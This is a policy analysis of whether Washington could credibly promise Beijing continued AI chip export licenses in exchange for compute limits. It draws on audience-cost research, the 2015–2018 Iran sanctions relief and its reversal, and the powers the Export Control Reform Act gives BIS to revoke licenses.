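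The audience-cost theory is weaker than it looked in the 1990s, even for threats, and it is harder to apply to a promise to hold back. The president in Tomz's experiments looks weak when he breaks his word, but a president who cancels Chinese chip licenses looks tough on a rival. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that experiments such as Tomz's mix two reactions, dislike of inconsistency and dislike of the threat itself. Voters would be similarly split if a president reversed chip relief. Some would object that he had gone back on a deal, and others would be pleased because they never liked the deal. If the second group is larger, the audience cost a is negative, and only the threat of retaliation gives the president a reason to keep the promise.

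Two experiments tested broken promises more directly. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that leaders also lose approval when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. This is the best evidence that the public can punish a broken promise of restraint, though going to war harms voters far more than revoking an export license does. In a 2014 study, Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a president who restricts trade in violation of an agreement. Respondents with no strong view on trade disapproved of the violation, but those with firm opinions hardly reacted to it. People who follow chip policy closely enough to notice a revoked license probably have firm opinions, so Chaudoin's result suggests that a president would lose little approval for breaking a promise on chips.

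Theorists have sometimes simply assumed that leaders are punished at home for breaking public assurances. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus built a model in which assurances help to settle crises, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out that the model depends on this assumption.

Of this research, the experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* comes closest to Beijing's problem, with the roles reversed. In March 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to advise a president in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the US recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens to put pressure on American forces if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept a territorial deal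 with Vietnam for the previous five years or had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents rated how likely China was to leave American forces alone after getting the islands, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 meant about even odds. The average was 1.7 when China had broken the Vietnam deal and about 2.1 when it had kept it. Chinese military superiority lowered the rating by about 0.2 and made the threat more believable. A record of restraint had no measurable effect on how believable the threat was, but it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

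A good record therefore helped, and it did not make China seem less tough. But five years of good behavior only moved respondents from slight distrust to neutrality. The researchers acknowledge that one episode with a third country is a fairly weak experimental treatment, and a longer record might have a larger effect.

The respondents were ordinary Americans judging China, not Chinese officials judging the United States. The researchers expect officials to react in the same direction, since officials tend to think further ahead, and a subset of respondents who resembled policymakers gave similar answers. The researchers did not vary China's form of government, so their result does not show whether a democracy's assurance to an adversary is more believable than an autocracy's. They list regime type among the things that might affect the credibility of assurances and leave it for others to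 study.

### What partisanship changes

Most of the data on alliances and sanctions come from decades when American parties were less hostile to each other than they are now. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) that extreme partisanship erodes the advantages democracies are supposed to have in foreign policy. In an April 2026 interview, *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, she says that as voters become more partisan, they care more about getting their preferred policy and less about the proper way to enter or leave an agreement. Polarization also makes Congress worse at checking the president. Presidents then make and break commitments alone when it suits them, and increasingly use executive agreements or nonbinding political commitments, which their successors can leave more easily.

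Part of her evidence is a survey of 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Half imagined that Kamala Harris had won and half that Trump had. All of them read about the president's response to a crisis with an American adversary. People approved of a response from their own party's president and disapproved of the same response from the other party's, and strong partisans did so most. The scenarios involved crises, not broken agreements, but if voters judge a canceled chip deal the same way, a new president who cancels the other party's deal will mainly anger people who already voted against him.

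Polarization also weakens one of the two reasons Mattes gives for democratic stability. She argues that democratic leaders need large coalitions, so one leader's supporters overlap with the next leader's. If 60% of voters backed each of two successive leaders, at least 20% must have backed both. With 51% each, the guaranteed overlap is 2%. Polarization pushes the real overlap toward that minimum, because few voters switch sides. Mattes was already worried about this in 2023, especially about presidents who undo a policy because the other party made it. Her second reason, that legislatures, courts and bureaucracies slow a leader down, depends on those institutions being willing to act against their own side.

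Myrick's main case of this is the Iran nuclear deal, which President Obama concluded without Republican support and Trump later left. China policy is less partisan. Myrick notes that American foreign policy is less polarized than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and she lists sanctions on hostile governments and competition in technology among the areas where the parties still cooperate. Agreement between the parties is probably worse for a chip deal than polarization, which would leave at least one party to defend relaxed controls. Neither party may defend them if both see China as a rival to outcompete.

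### Whether an executive chip deal would qualify

If a president made a chips-for-limits deal alone, by promising to grant licenses, it would lack the approval that Martin thought made promises stick. In 2019, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long American agreements survived and found that treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, outlasted executive agreements. Presidents may save the treaty process for bargains they expect to last, so the Senate vote itself may explain only part of the gap. China's 22 years of normal tariffs under yearly waivers also suggest that the default matters at least as much as a vote of approval.

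*Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun 2007), a study of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, found that governments were more likely to break an alliance when one member's international power or domestic institutions had changed, or when a member had formed a new outside alliance. A chip deal would be fragile because it would itself shift power, and because AI is advancing so fast that a limit both sides accepted one year could look foolish the next.

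Leeds and Savun also found that governments were less likely to break alliances tied to cooperation on other issues. A president could create such a tie without Congress by linking chips to something Washington needs from China. Doing so would raise r, the cost of retaliation, which matters more if a is small or negative. But a linked deal has more ways to fail. A quarrel over minerals or farm purchases could stop the chips even if China were keeping to its compute limits.

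A deal made in small steps could also build the record of restraint that influenced respondents in the survey about the islands, though it is less clear whether that record would belong to the president or the country. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth which suggests that reputations attach to leaders more than to countries when a leader has unusual influence over the policy. They give Trump's reputation for unpredictability as an example. If one president decides who gets chips, Beijing may credit several years of kept promises to that president and judge the next one afresh.

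## 2015–2018: sanctions relief for Iran, granted and withdrawn

In January 2016 the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits that international inspectors could check. A new president began restoring the sanctions in May 2018, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Iran deal is closer to a chips-for-limits deal than the Soviet trade agreement was, because Iran accepted ceilings on a sensitive technology partly in return for permission to buy advanced goods under American export licenses.

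### How the relief worked

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran had to act first, removing thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad. On January 16, 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and US sanctions relief took effect. The Soviet Union had been more careful in 1972, when it made most of its Lend-Lease payments conditional on lower US tariffs.

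The Obama administration eased sanctions by revoking executive orders, taking Iranian people and companies off sanctions lists, and issuing general licenses that reopened some trade (Congressional Research Service, 2018). None of these steps needed a vote in Congress, and a later president could reverse all of them alone.

Other sanctions were written into laws that Obama could not repeal, so he used the presidential waivers in those laws. Each waiver suspended a restriction for a fixed period. The laws stayed in force, so a restriction would return if the president did not renew its waiver. *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen, 2018) lists four such laws. Three had waivers lasting about six months. The fourth, a section of the 2012 defense bill aimed at Iran's oil sales and at foreign banks that dealt with its central bank, needed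 a new waiver every 120 days. To keep the relief going for a four-year term, a president would have to renew that waiver about twelve times and the others about eight times each.

Relief that depends on temporary waivers can last, as China's 22 years of normal tariffs showed. But the waivers protect it only from a hostile Congress, not from a hostile president, who can end it by letting them lapse.

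### Congress's warnings

In March 2015, before the deal was reached, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. They wrote that they would regard any agreement not approved by Congress as one between Obama and Iran's supreme leader. They warned that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen" and that later Congresses could change its terms. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain in office well beyond that.

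Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a "propaganda ploy" and replied that such a revocation would be a blatant violation of international law (Rome, 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). The two sides disagreed in public about whether the promise would bind Obama's successor, and they went ahead without settling the question.

In May Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. It barred Obama from waiving any more sanctions laws during a congressional review period, which turned out to last 60 days. If Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval, he could not waive them afterward either. The act stated that the deal could start without a vote, but that "only Congress can permanently modify or eliminate" the sanctions it had imposed.

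Opponents therefore had to pass a resolution through both chambers and then override the veto that was certain to follow. In the Senate they got 58 votes to end debate, two short of the 60 they needed. The deadline passed on September 17 without a resolution (Congressional Research Service 2016). Obama could go ahead with sanctions relief, but the vote had shown Iran that a majority of the Senate opposed it.

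The act required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was meeting certain conditions, such as fully implementing the deal. The president also had to certify that sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done and vital to US national security. Because this second requirement depended on the president's judgment of American interests, Iran could meet every nuclear limit and still fail it if the president changed his mind or a new president disagreed.

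If the president withheld the certification, party leaders could introduce a bill, its wording fixed in advance, to restore the sanctions. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate.

### The withdrawal

President Trump withheld certification in October 2017 because he said the relief was not appropriate and proportionate. He also said that American participation "can be cancelled by me, as President, at any time." Republicans controlled both chambers, but Congress did not use the fast procedure to restore the sanctions. Trump ended the relief himself, whereas the Soviet deal had failed because Congress would not deliver what a president had promised.

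Trump renewed the waivers once more in January 2018 and set conditions for renewing them again: immediate inspections wherever inspectors asked, a guarantee that Iran would never come close to a nuclear weapon, nuclear restrictions with no end date, and severe sanctions over Iranian missiles. He also wanted allies to act against Iran's support for armed groups, its cyber activity and its human rights abuses. Most of these demands went beyond the 2015 deal. Iran could not protect its sanctions relief by complying with that deal alone, which made this another case of Pauly's problem of multiple demands.

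On May 8, four days before the 120-day waiver expired, Trump announced that he would restore all the sanctions. He used neither the deal's procedure for disputes nor the review act's procedure for reporting a serious breach, as Katzman and his coauthors explain. Either would have required him to accuse Iran of breaking the nuclear terms, an accusation that the inspectors' findings did not support.

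The next day, the head of the IAEA confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments (Amano, 2018, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). The agency had told the Security Council the same thing 11 times since January 2016, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Report of the Secretary-General*. A senior State Department official had also said in March that Iran was in compliance. Iran's stock of heavy water, which certain reactors use, had exceeded the 130-ton limit twice in 2016, but Iran exported the excess both times.

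For Beijing, this means that even good verification would not guarantee that the US keeps its promise. Inspectors can show Washington that China is under a compute ceiling, but a president can disregard their reports.

### What happened to the airliners

Airliner sales are the part of the Iran deal most like chip sales. Iran's fleet was very old, and in January 2016 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) promised a favorable policy on new planes in its *Statement of Licensing Policy for Activities Related to the Export or Re-Export*. Each sale still needed its own license, including sales by European manufacturers. Airbus came under the rules because American companies made more than 10% of the parts in its jets, according to Fortune's *Trump's Iran Deal Exit Halts Historic, $40 Billion Boeing, Airbus Deals* (2018).

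The national airline, Iran Air, ordered 200 planes. Arab News' *IranAir gets 5 more ATR regional planes before sanctions* (2018) is the source for the deliveries below. ATR is a French-Italian maker of small propeller-driven airliners.

| Manufacturer | Planes ordered by Iran Air | Planes delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 100 | 3 |
| Boeing | 80 | 0 |
| ATR | 20 | 13 |

Only 16 of the 200 airliners arrived, or 8%. Much of the shortfall is because airliners take years to build, and Boeing did not sign its contract until December 2016. Relief that lasts 28 months doesn't help much with goods that take longer to deliver. Chips take months to make, so China would probably receive a larger share of its orders in the same time.

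Boeing's license was valid until September 2020, according to a person involved in the deal cited in *Mnuchin: US Revoking Boeing, Airbus Licenses to Sell Jets to Iran*, a Reuters story carried by VOA. But on the day of Trump's announcement, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the government would revoke Boeing's and Airbus's licenses. OFAC withdrew the licensing policy and said in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) that it would return pending applications without acting on them.

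The government had also made a promise about what would happen if sanctions returned. Treasury guidance from December 2016, which Iran Watch reprints as *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), said that the deal did not protect existing contracts but that companies would generally get 180 days to wind down their business, including business under revoked licenses. In 2018 the aircraft makers got 90 days, and they complained that they couldn't use even those because they needed licenses to deliver anything and Washington was revoking them.

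ATR had already built planes for Iran and lobbied the US Treasury for temporary licenses to deliver them. On August 4, two days before the deadline, five of the planes took off from Toulouse at one-minute intervals. In *A race against Trump*, Dron (2019) reports hearing that another three could have left with one more day. ATR had to find other buyers for the seven left behind, which it had fitted with extra emergency oxygen for flights over Iran's mountains. A company that makes a special chip for China similarly risks having to find other buyers if the US withdraws permission to sell it there.

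Washington did keep some of its promises. It did not punish companies for business they had done while the relief was in force, and it let foreign companies collect payment for goods they had already delivered. Iran also kept its planes, although Dron reports that the country had only about $5 million worth of spare parts and would struggle to service the engines.

### What the relief was worth before it ended

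Iran gained a lot from the relief at first. Crude oil exports rose from 1.4 million barrels a day in the fiscal year 2015/16 to an estimated 2.5 million two years later, according to the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). The economy grew 12.5% in 2016/17, but the non-oil sector grew only 3.3%, and fixed investment fell from 23.3% of the economy to 20.9%. The IMF expected continuing uncertainty to hold back foreign investment and new links with foreign banks.

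A little arithmetic suggests why oil recovered and investment did not. Suppose that a foreign company earns e in each year that the relief survives, and that the relief has a chance p of surviving each year. Ignoring interest, the company can expect to earn

e × (p + p² + p³ + …) = e × p / (1 − p).

If p is 90%, that comes to nine years of earnings. At 75% it is three years, and at 60% it is one and a half. A factory that costs four years of earnings is worth building only in the first case. Someone buying a cargo of oil has almost nothing to lose if the sanctions return next year, so he buys in all three cases.

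Companies did hesitate. *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Two* (2018) describes a survey that Crisis Group conducted in December 2017 and January 2018 of 63 senior managers responsible for Iranian business at multinational companies. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *As Delays Mount in Iran, Executives and Employers Face Tough Career Choices*, 83% said that companies were moving more slowly than they could. A third reported delays of more than two years, as long as the relief had existed. The sample was small and left out companies that had been scared off completely, since it included only those still pursuing business in Iran. Boeing was cautious too. It never put the Iran Air planes in its official order book because it never received a deposit, and it gave other customers the delivery slots tentatively meant for Iran in 2018.

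It's harder to say how much of this hesitation came from fear that the sanctions would return. The law firm Steptoe wrote in December 2016 that the lack of a guaranteed wind-down period had made business with Iran riskier from the start. In 2017 RUSI, a British defense think tank, also linked Iran's disappointing gains to doubts about Washington's commitment.

But banks had reasons to stay away besides the fear that sanctions would return. American sanctions over terrorism and missiles remained, and most Americans still could not do business with Iran. The Washington Institute, a think tank, faulted the IMF for neglecting the failings of Iran's own banks. By some Iranian estimates, borrowers had stopped repaying 30% or more of those banks' loans. Fear of renewed sanctions probably still did real damage, especially after Trump's threats in late 2017.

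The earlier example of Beijing's gamble treated g, the yearly gain from a deal, as fixed, but Iran's gain shrank because others doubted the deal would last. If the same doubts cut g from 4 to 2 while L, the loss from a cutoff, stayed at 12, the break-even chance of survival would rise from 75% to 86%. Chips are partly protected from this effect because a buyer can use them as soon as they arrive. A data center or software designed around American chips is less protected because, like the factory, its value depends more on the deal lasting.

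### The defense of the withdrawal

The Obama administration had told Congress in November 2015, in a letter to Congressman Mike Pompeo, that the deal was a nonbinding political commitment. Pompeo was secretary of state when Trump withdrew. European governments argued that the Security Council had made the deal binding by endorsing it. Under American law, though, Trump apparently didn't need anyone's permission to restore the sanctions.

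Trump's defenders can also argue that Congress never approved the deal and that its opponents warned Iran it might not last. Iran's leaders agreed to it anyway, presumably because they thought the relief was worth having for as long as it lasted. On this view, Trump did not break a promise made by the United States, because Obama could make the promise only on his own behalf.

Trump also thought the deal itself was bad because it gave Iran money that could pay for missiles and armed groups, and because its main nuclear restrictions would eventually expire. He predicted that renewed sanctions would make Iran negotiate a better one, but that did not happen in the years that followed. The Congressional Research Service reports that European governments tried and failed to preserve the deal's economic benefits for Iran, and that from mid-2019 Iran reduced its compliance while refusing talks on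 a broader agreement.

The legal defense of the withdrawal is fairly strong, but it should not reassure Beijing, because it would apply equally well to withdrawing chip licenses that a president had promised on his own authority. Most of that defense would no longer apply if Congress approved the promise, but a president might still break it. Presidents have left even treaties that the Senate approved, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

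Other governments kept negotiating with Washington. The day after the withdrawal, Katzman and his coauthors suggested that North Korea might become reluctant to make a nuclear deal, but Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore a month later. Kim signed only a short statement with few specifics, so he was relying little on US promises.

China had helped to negotiate the Iran deal and, like the other powers, said publicly that it was working and that nobody should put it at risk. Because those statements were about Iran, they are weak evidence of how Chinese officials rate American promises to China. China would also be bargaining from a stronger position than Iran, whose main recourse under the deal was to stop complying itself. Iran waited a year to do so, and resuming nuclear work risked military attack.

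## 2018–2024: how US law lets the government withdraw an export license

Boeing's license to sell airliners to Iran ran until September 2020, and Washington moved to revoke it more than two years early. Chip exports fall under a different department and law, but BIS has at least as much freedom to revoke licenses. It can withdraw a chip license without notice or accusing anyone of a violation, and the seller has little chance of getting a court to reverse the decision.

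### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

President Trump signed the Act on August 13, 2018, as part of that year's defense bill. It replaced a 1979 law that had lapsed in August 2001. In the 17 years between, presidents used a separate law on national emergencies to keep in effect the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS writes and enforces. Limiting BIS's powers under the 2018 Act might therefore not stop a determined president, who could use the emergency law again.

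The Act covers exports from the United States, later shipments of those goods to another country, and transfers within a country. BIS listed its main powers in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). BIS can draw up a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, forbid unlicensed exports, and, unless another law prohibits it, take "any other action necessary" to carry out the Act. Congress set broad aims, such as protecting national security, and left the executive branch to decide which chips China may buy.

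Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and usually wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything BIS does under the Act from those steps. Before amending the EAR, the president must notify one committee in each chamber and explain why, but the section gives the committees no power to block the change.

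The 1979 law had the same exemption, but in that law Congress also declared that it wanted public comment on new controls wherever practicable, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. Section 4821 contains no such declaration. ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, had urged Congress to repeal the old exemption as unnecessary. The best argument for keeping the exemption is that buyers would stockpile during any comment period.

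Section 4821 also exempts export-control decisions from the law under which companies normally ask judges to overturn an agency's arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority under the Act. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, made the second argument after the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in 2020. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2022 because such a claim requires an obvious violation of the statute. Compensation is also unlikely. In 1993 another appeals court denied it to Mitchell Arms, a dealer whose rifle import permits the government had revoked, because the permits had not given the company a property right.

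### One license from application to delivery

If Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, BIS handles the application under the licensing procedure in *Part 750* of the EAR.

BIS has nine days after registering the application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, or send it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and they have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of a joint committee decides, and the losing side can appeal through two higher bodies to the president.

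BIS is supposed to settle every application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. But a decision can take much longer, because the clock stops while Nvidia answers questions or negotiates conditions, and it can also stop while officials check the buyer or seek a government's assurance about how the buyer will use the chips. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) describes a US-China Business Council survey in which many American companies reported long delays.

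If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must give Nvidia its legal basis in writing and 20 days to respond. If BIS approves the license, it sets a maximum quantity and dollar value. The license generally lasts four years, though BIS can choose a shorter period, and it may carry conditions that Nvidia has to pass on to the buyer. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day BIS issued it.

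Under section 750.8, all licenses are "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice." Part 750 does not require the departments to vote before a revocation. Nvidia could appeal afterward, but only to the under secretary who runs BIS.

Until March 2011, the sentence allowed revocation only when BIS knew that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. BIS deleted that condition, according to the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011), so that it could also stop licensed sales that the United States later objected to, for example on foreign policy grounds. It called the change a clarification and put it into effect immediately. A Chinese buyer can therefore no longer defend its license by pointing to its own good conduct, just as Iran's compliance did not preserve its sanctions relief.

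Standing exceptions in the EAR let some goods move without an individual license. These exceptions are no more secure than a license, since BIS can revoke them too, according to the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

### Chips ordered, in transit and delivered

Suppose BIS revokes the license when 4,000 of the 10,000 chips have arrived, 1,000 are on a ship and 5,000 are still on order.

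Nvidia can no longer ship the 5,000 chips. The Chinese company may have a claim to its deposit, depending on the contract, but not to the chips. The company doesn't hold the license, so BIS doesn't deal with it.

BIS can order the carrier to return the 1,000 chips or unload them at any port of call. When it tightens a rule, it often lets goods already on their way continue. For example, a November 2026 rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies gave some shipments a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But BIS decides each time whether to offer one.

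The 4,000 delivered chips keep working. American law still applies to them, so the buyer would need permission to resell them, but no American official can collect them from a data center in China. Washington can make them less useful by stopping repairs, spare parts and technical support. A cutoff still does limited damage at first, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. A company that receives 10,000 chips a year and runs each for five years eventually has 50,000 in use, and a year after a cutoff it still has 40,000. Its competitors will have bought newer chips by then, so it falls behind them faster than its chip count drops.

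Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are more exposed to US controls. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips in any data center worldwide that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 points each. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule can apply when an owner changes the use of chips it already has, even if the owner took no part in the original export. Data centers already over the limit got 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Washington can't seize those chips either, but a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers.

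### Letters that take effect at once

BIS can stop a company's sales without revoking a license or amending a rule. It can send the company an "is-informed letter," which imposes a license requirement on that company alone. Several sections of the EAR allow this, each for a particular risk, including nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and supercomputers. Section 744.21 covers goods that might end up with a military user in China or certain other countries. BIS can give the notice orally at first if it confirms it in writing within two working days.

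A letter can take effect on arrival because the company it binds has just read it, whereas a published rule has to reach everyone it binds. BIS has no duty to publish the letter. It also does not appear to need to warn the two congressional committees, because section 4821 requires advance notice only of amendments to the regulations. The public usually finds out when the company tells its investors.

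On August 26, 2022, Nvidia received such a letter about China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing, which describes a license requirement "effective immediately" for the A100, its leading chip at the time, and the forthcoming H100. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also received new requirements and said they would stop it from selling its MI250 chip to China.

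The official reason for the letter was the risk of military use. According to finanzen.at (2022), the letter put about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales in doubt, and the company warned that it might be unable to support customers who already owned A100s. Nvidia disclosed this on August 31, five days after the letter arrived.

BIS soon allowed Nvidia to continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100 and to keep using its Hong Kong logistics center for a year, but it did not reopen sales to Chinese customers. Six weeks after the letter, BIS wrote much the same restriction into the October 2022 rule. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that September that BIS rarely used is-informed letters. BIS used them again in 2025, for the H20 and for chip design software.

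A letter affects one company and leaves the general rule unchanged. That gives Beijing only limited protection, because Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, so a letter to Nvidia works almost like a ban.

### Standing permission for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

More recently, the US government withdrew an arrangement for foreign-owned chip plants in China. In 2007 BIS created a status called validated end-user, which lets a named plant receive listed American goods without a separate license for each supplier. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, have large plants in China that depend on American equipment. When the October 2022 rule restricted that equipment, BIS gave them a waiver, which it replaced a year later by expanding their validated end-user status. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS had worked with the South Korean government to avoid harmful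 disruptions to supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had similar permission for its plant in Nanjing.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced it would remove Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants from the list, including a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. BIS called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole." The published notice did not accuse the companies of breaking any condition, and BIS took no comments. BIS gave the companies until December 31 and estimated that suppliers would have to file 1,000 more license applications a year. Within days it also withdrew TSMC's status. TSMC had warned in its annual report that this could happen at any time, according to heise online's *Fab in China*. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused the United States of using export controls as a tool.

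Officials said they intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating (Fortune, 2025), and in the last days of December they granted Samsung and SK Hynix licenses covering equipment for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC also received a license. Like the plant's old status, it spared suppliers from applying one by one, according to a company statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025).

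The new licenses are worse than what they replaced because they last a year and limit quantities. BIS said in August 2025 that it did not intend to approve equipment for expanding or upgrading the plants. SK Hynix still wanted to increase production at Dalian, and its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two factories in New York if Washington agreed to the increase. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department neither granted nor formally denied the licenses for the expansion. The Treasury, which would have had to waive separate investment rules, was waiting to see what Commerce did. SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 license just to keep the Dalian plant running.

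On December 4 Solidigm dropped the New York plan. A source in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) also blamed a weak market for this type of memory, so the missing licenses are only part of the explanation.

Beijing could take some comfort from the four months' warning and from the plants never losing their supplies. But these companies come from countries closely allied with the United States, and one of them offered a very large investment in return for a license. They still went from permission with no end date to having to ask again every year. Chinese chip buyers could end up in a similar position, with Washington continuing the relief but renewing it only for short periods.

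### Five forms a promise could take

A president who wanted to reassure Beijing could make the promise in a stronger legal form than a license. The table assumes that the chips still need export permission.

| Form of the promise | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| License policy | BIS or the president | The same day, or gradually by not deciding applications |
| Regulation | BIS or the president | On publication, or sooner for one company by letter |
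| Executive agreement | The president | The same day in practice, though leaving formally may take longer |
| Treaty | The president, by withdrawing | Often six months to a year of notice, though chip sales could stop sooner |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of both chambers | Usually months or years |

A license policy sets how officials treat applications. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in a rule that took effect on publication in the Federal Register. The rule committed BIS only to considering each application, so BIS could approve none of them without changing the policy.

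A regulation could go further and remove the license requirement for some chips. Then there would be no license to revoke, but BIS could restore the requirement as quickly as it had removed it. BIS can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, but it did not formally remove most of the rule until 18 months later. Temporary relief can also be granted for very short periods. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of a rule on Chinese companies' subsidiaries by just two months, to January 10, 2027.

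BIS also does not always make the decisions. When it released the data center rule, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. An understanding between Chinese officials and the Commerce Department would not bind the Treasury or the National Security Council.

The president could promise Beijing in an executive agreement that licenses would continue. Breaking a binding agreement would violate international law, which might matter to other governments. But the agreement would not change the EAR, so BIS could still revoke every license immediately. The Iran deal was even weaker because the Obama administration described it as nonbinding.

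A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which makes it harder to obtain than to leave. The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. In December 1978 President Carter gave Taiwan a year's notice that he was ending its defense treaty with the United States, without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without settling whether Carter could end the treaty alone. Beijing had demanded the end of that treaty as a condition for diplomatic relations, so it has benefited from the same power that would make a chip treaty less secure.

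Congress has tried to restrain presidents since then. It required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which covers surveillance flights, but the first Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without waiting. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the approval of the Senate or Congress, but it is unclear whether courts would enforce it.

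Congress can also override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later law that contradicts it. The leading case involved an 1880 treaty with China that let Chinese laborers already living in the United States leave and come back. American officials later issued certificates to those who traveled. On October 1, 1888, Congress canceled about 20,000 of these certificates while Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in California for 12 years, was on a ship back to San Francisco. Officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1889 that the new law was valid although it broke the treaty, and that the government could revoke his permission to return "at any time, at its pleasure."

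A statute would best protect chip relief from a change of president. Congress could, for example, order BIS to approve sales as long as inspectors found that China was within its compute limits. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the president wants to end the relief and an independent 20% chance that majorities in Congress do. The president alone can end relief that rests on licenses, so it would have an 80% chance of surviving one year and a 41% chance of surviving four. Ignoring veto overrides, relief that rests on a statute would end only if both the president and Congress wanted it to, which raises those chances to 96% and 85%.

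The real advantage would be smaller, because the two chances are not independent. A crisis over Taiwan could turn the president and Congress against the deal in the same week. If they always changed their minds together, the statute would add nothing. Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2026 to cancel chip licenses, so a president who wants a deal may not be able to get such a statute.

Unless Congress also narrowed the exemption in section 4821, a president could ignore the statute and Nvidia might have no way to sue. He could also declare a national emergency over China's chips and block the sales, unless Congress restricted the emergency law that kept export controls in force from 2001 to 2018.

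## January to early July 2025: rules canceled, chips banned, design software cut off and restored

In its first six months, the second Trump administration canceled a worldwide chip rule, banned Nvidia's main chip for China and warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's chips. It also cut off Chinese companies' access to chip design software, then restored it about five weeks later. In June the two governments agreed to ease export restrictions on each other, so the episode is a small but direct test of whether Washington delivers relief it has negotiated with Beijing, although none of these measures was part of a deal on compute limits.

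### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It created a license requirement for advanced AI chips sent to any country, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). How many chips a buyer could get then depended on which of three groups its country belonged to:

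- Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy for use in those countries more or less without limit.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off.
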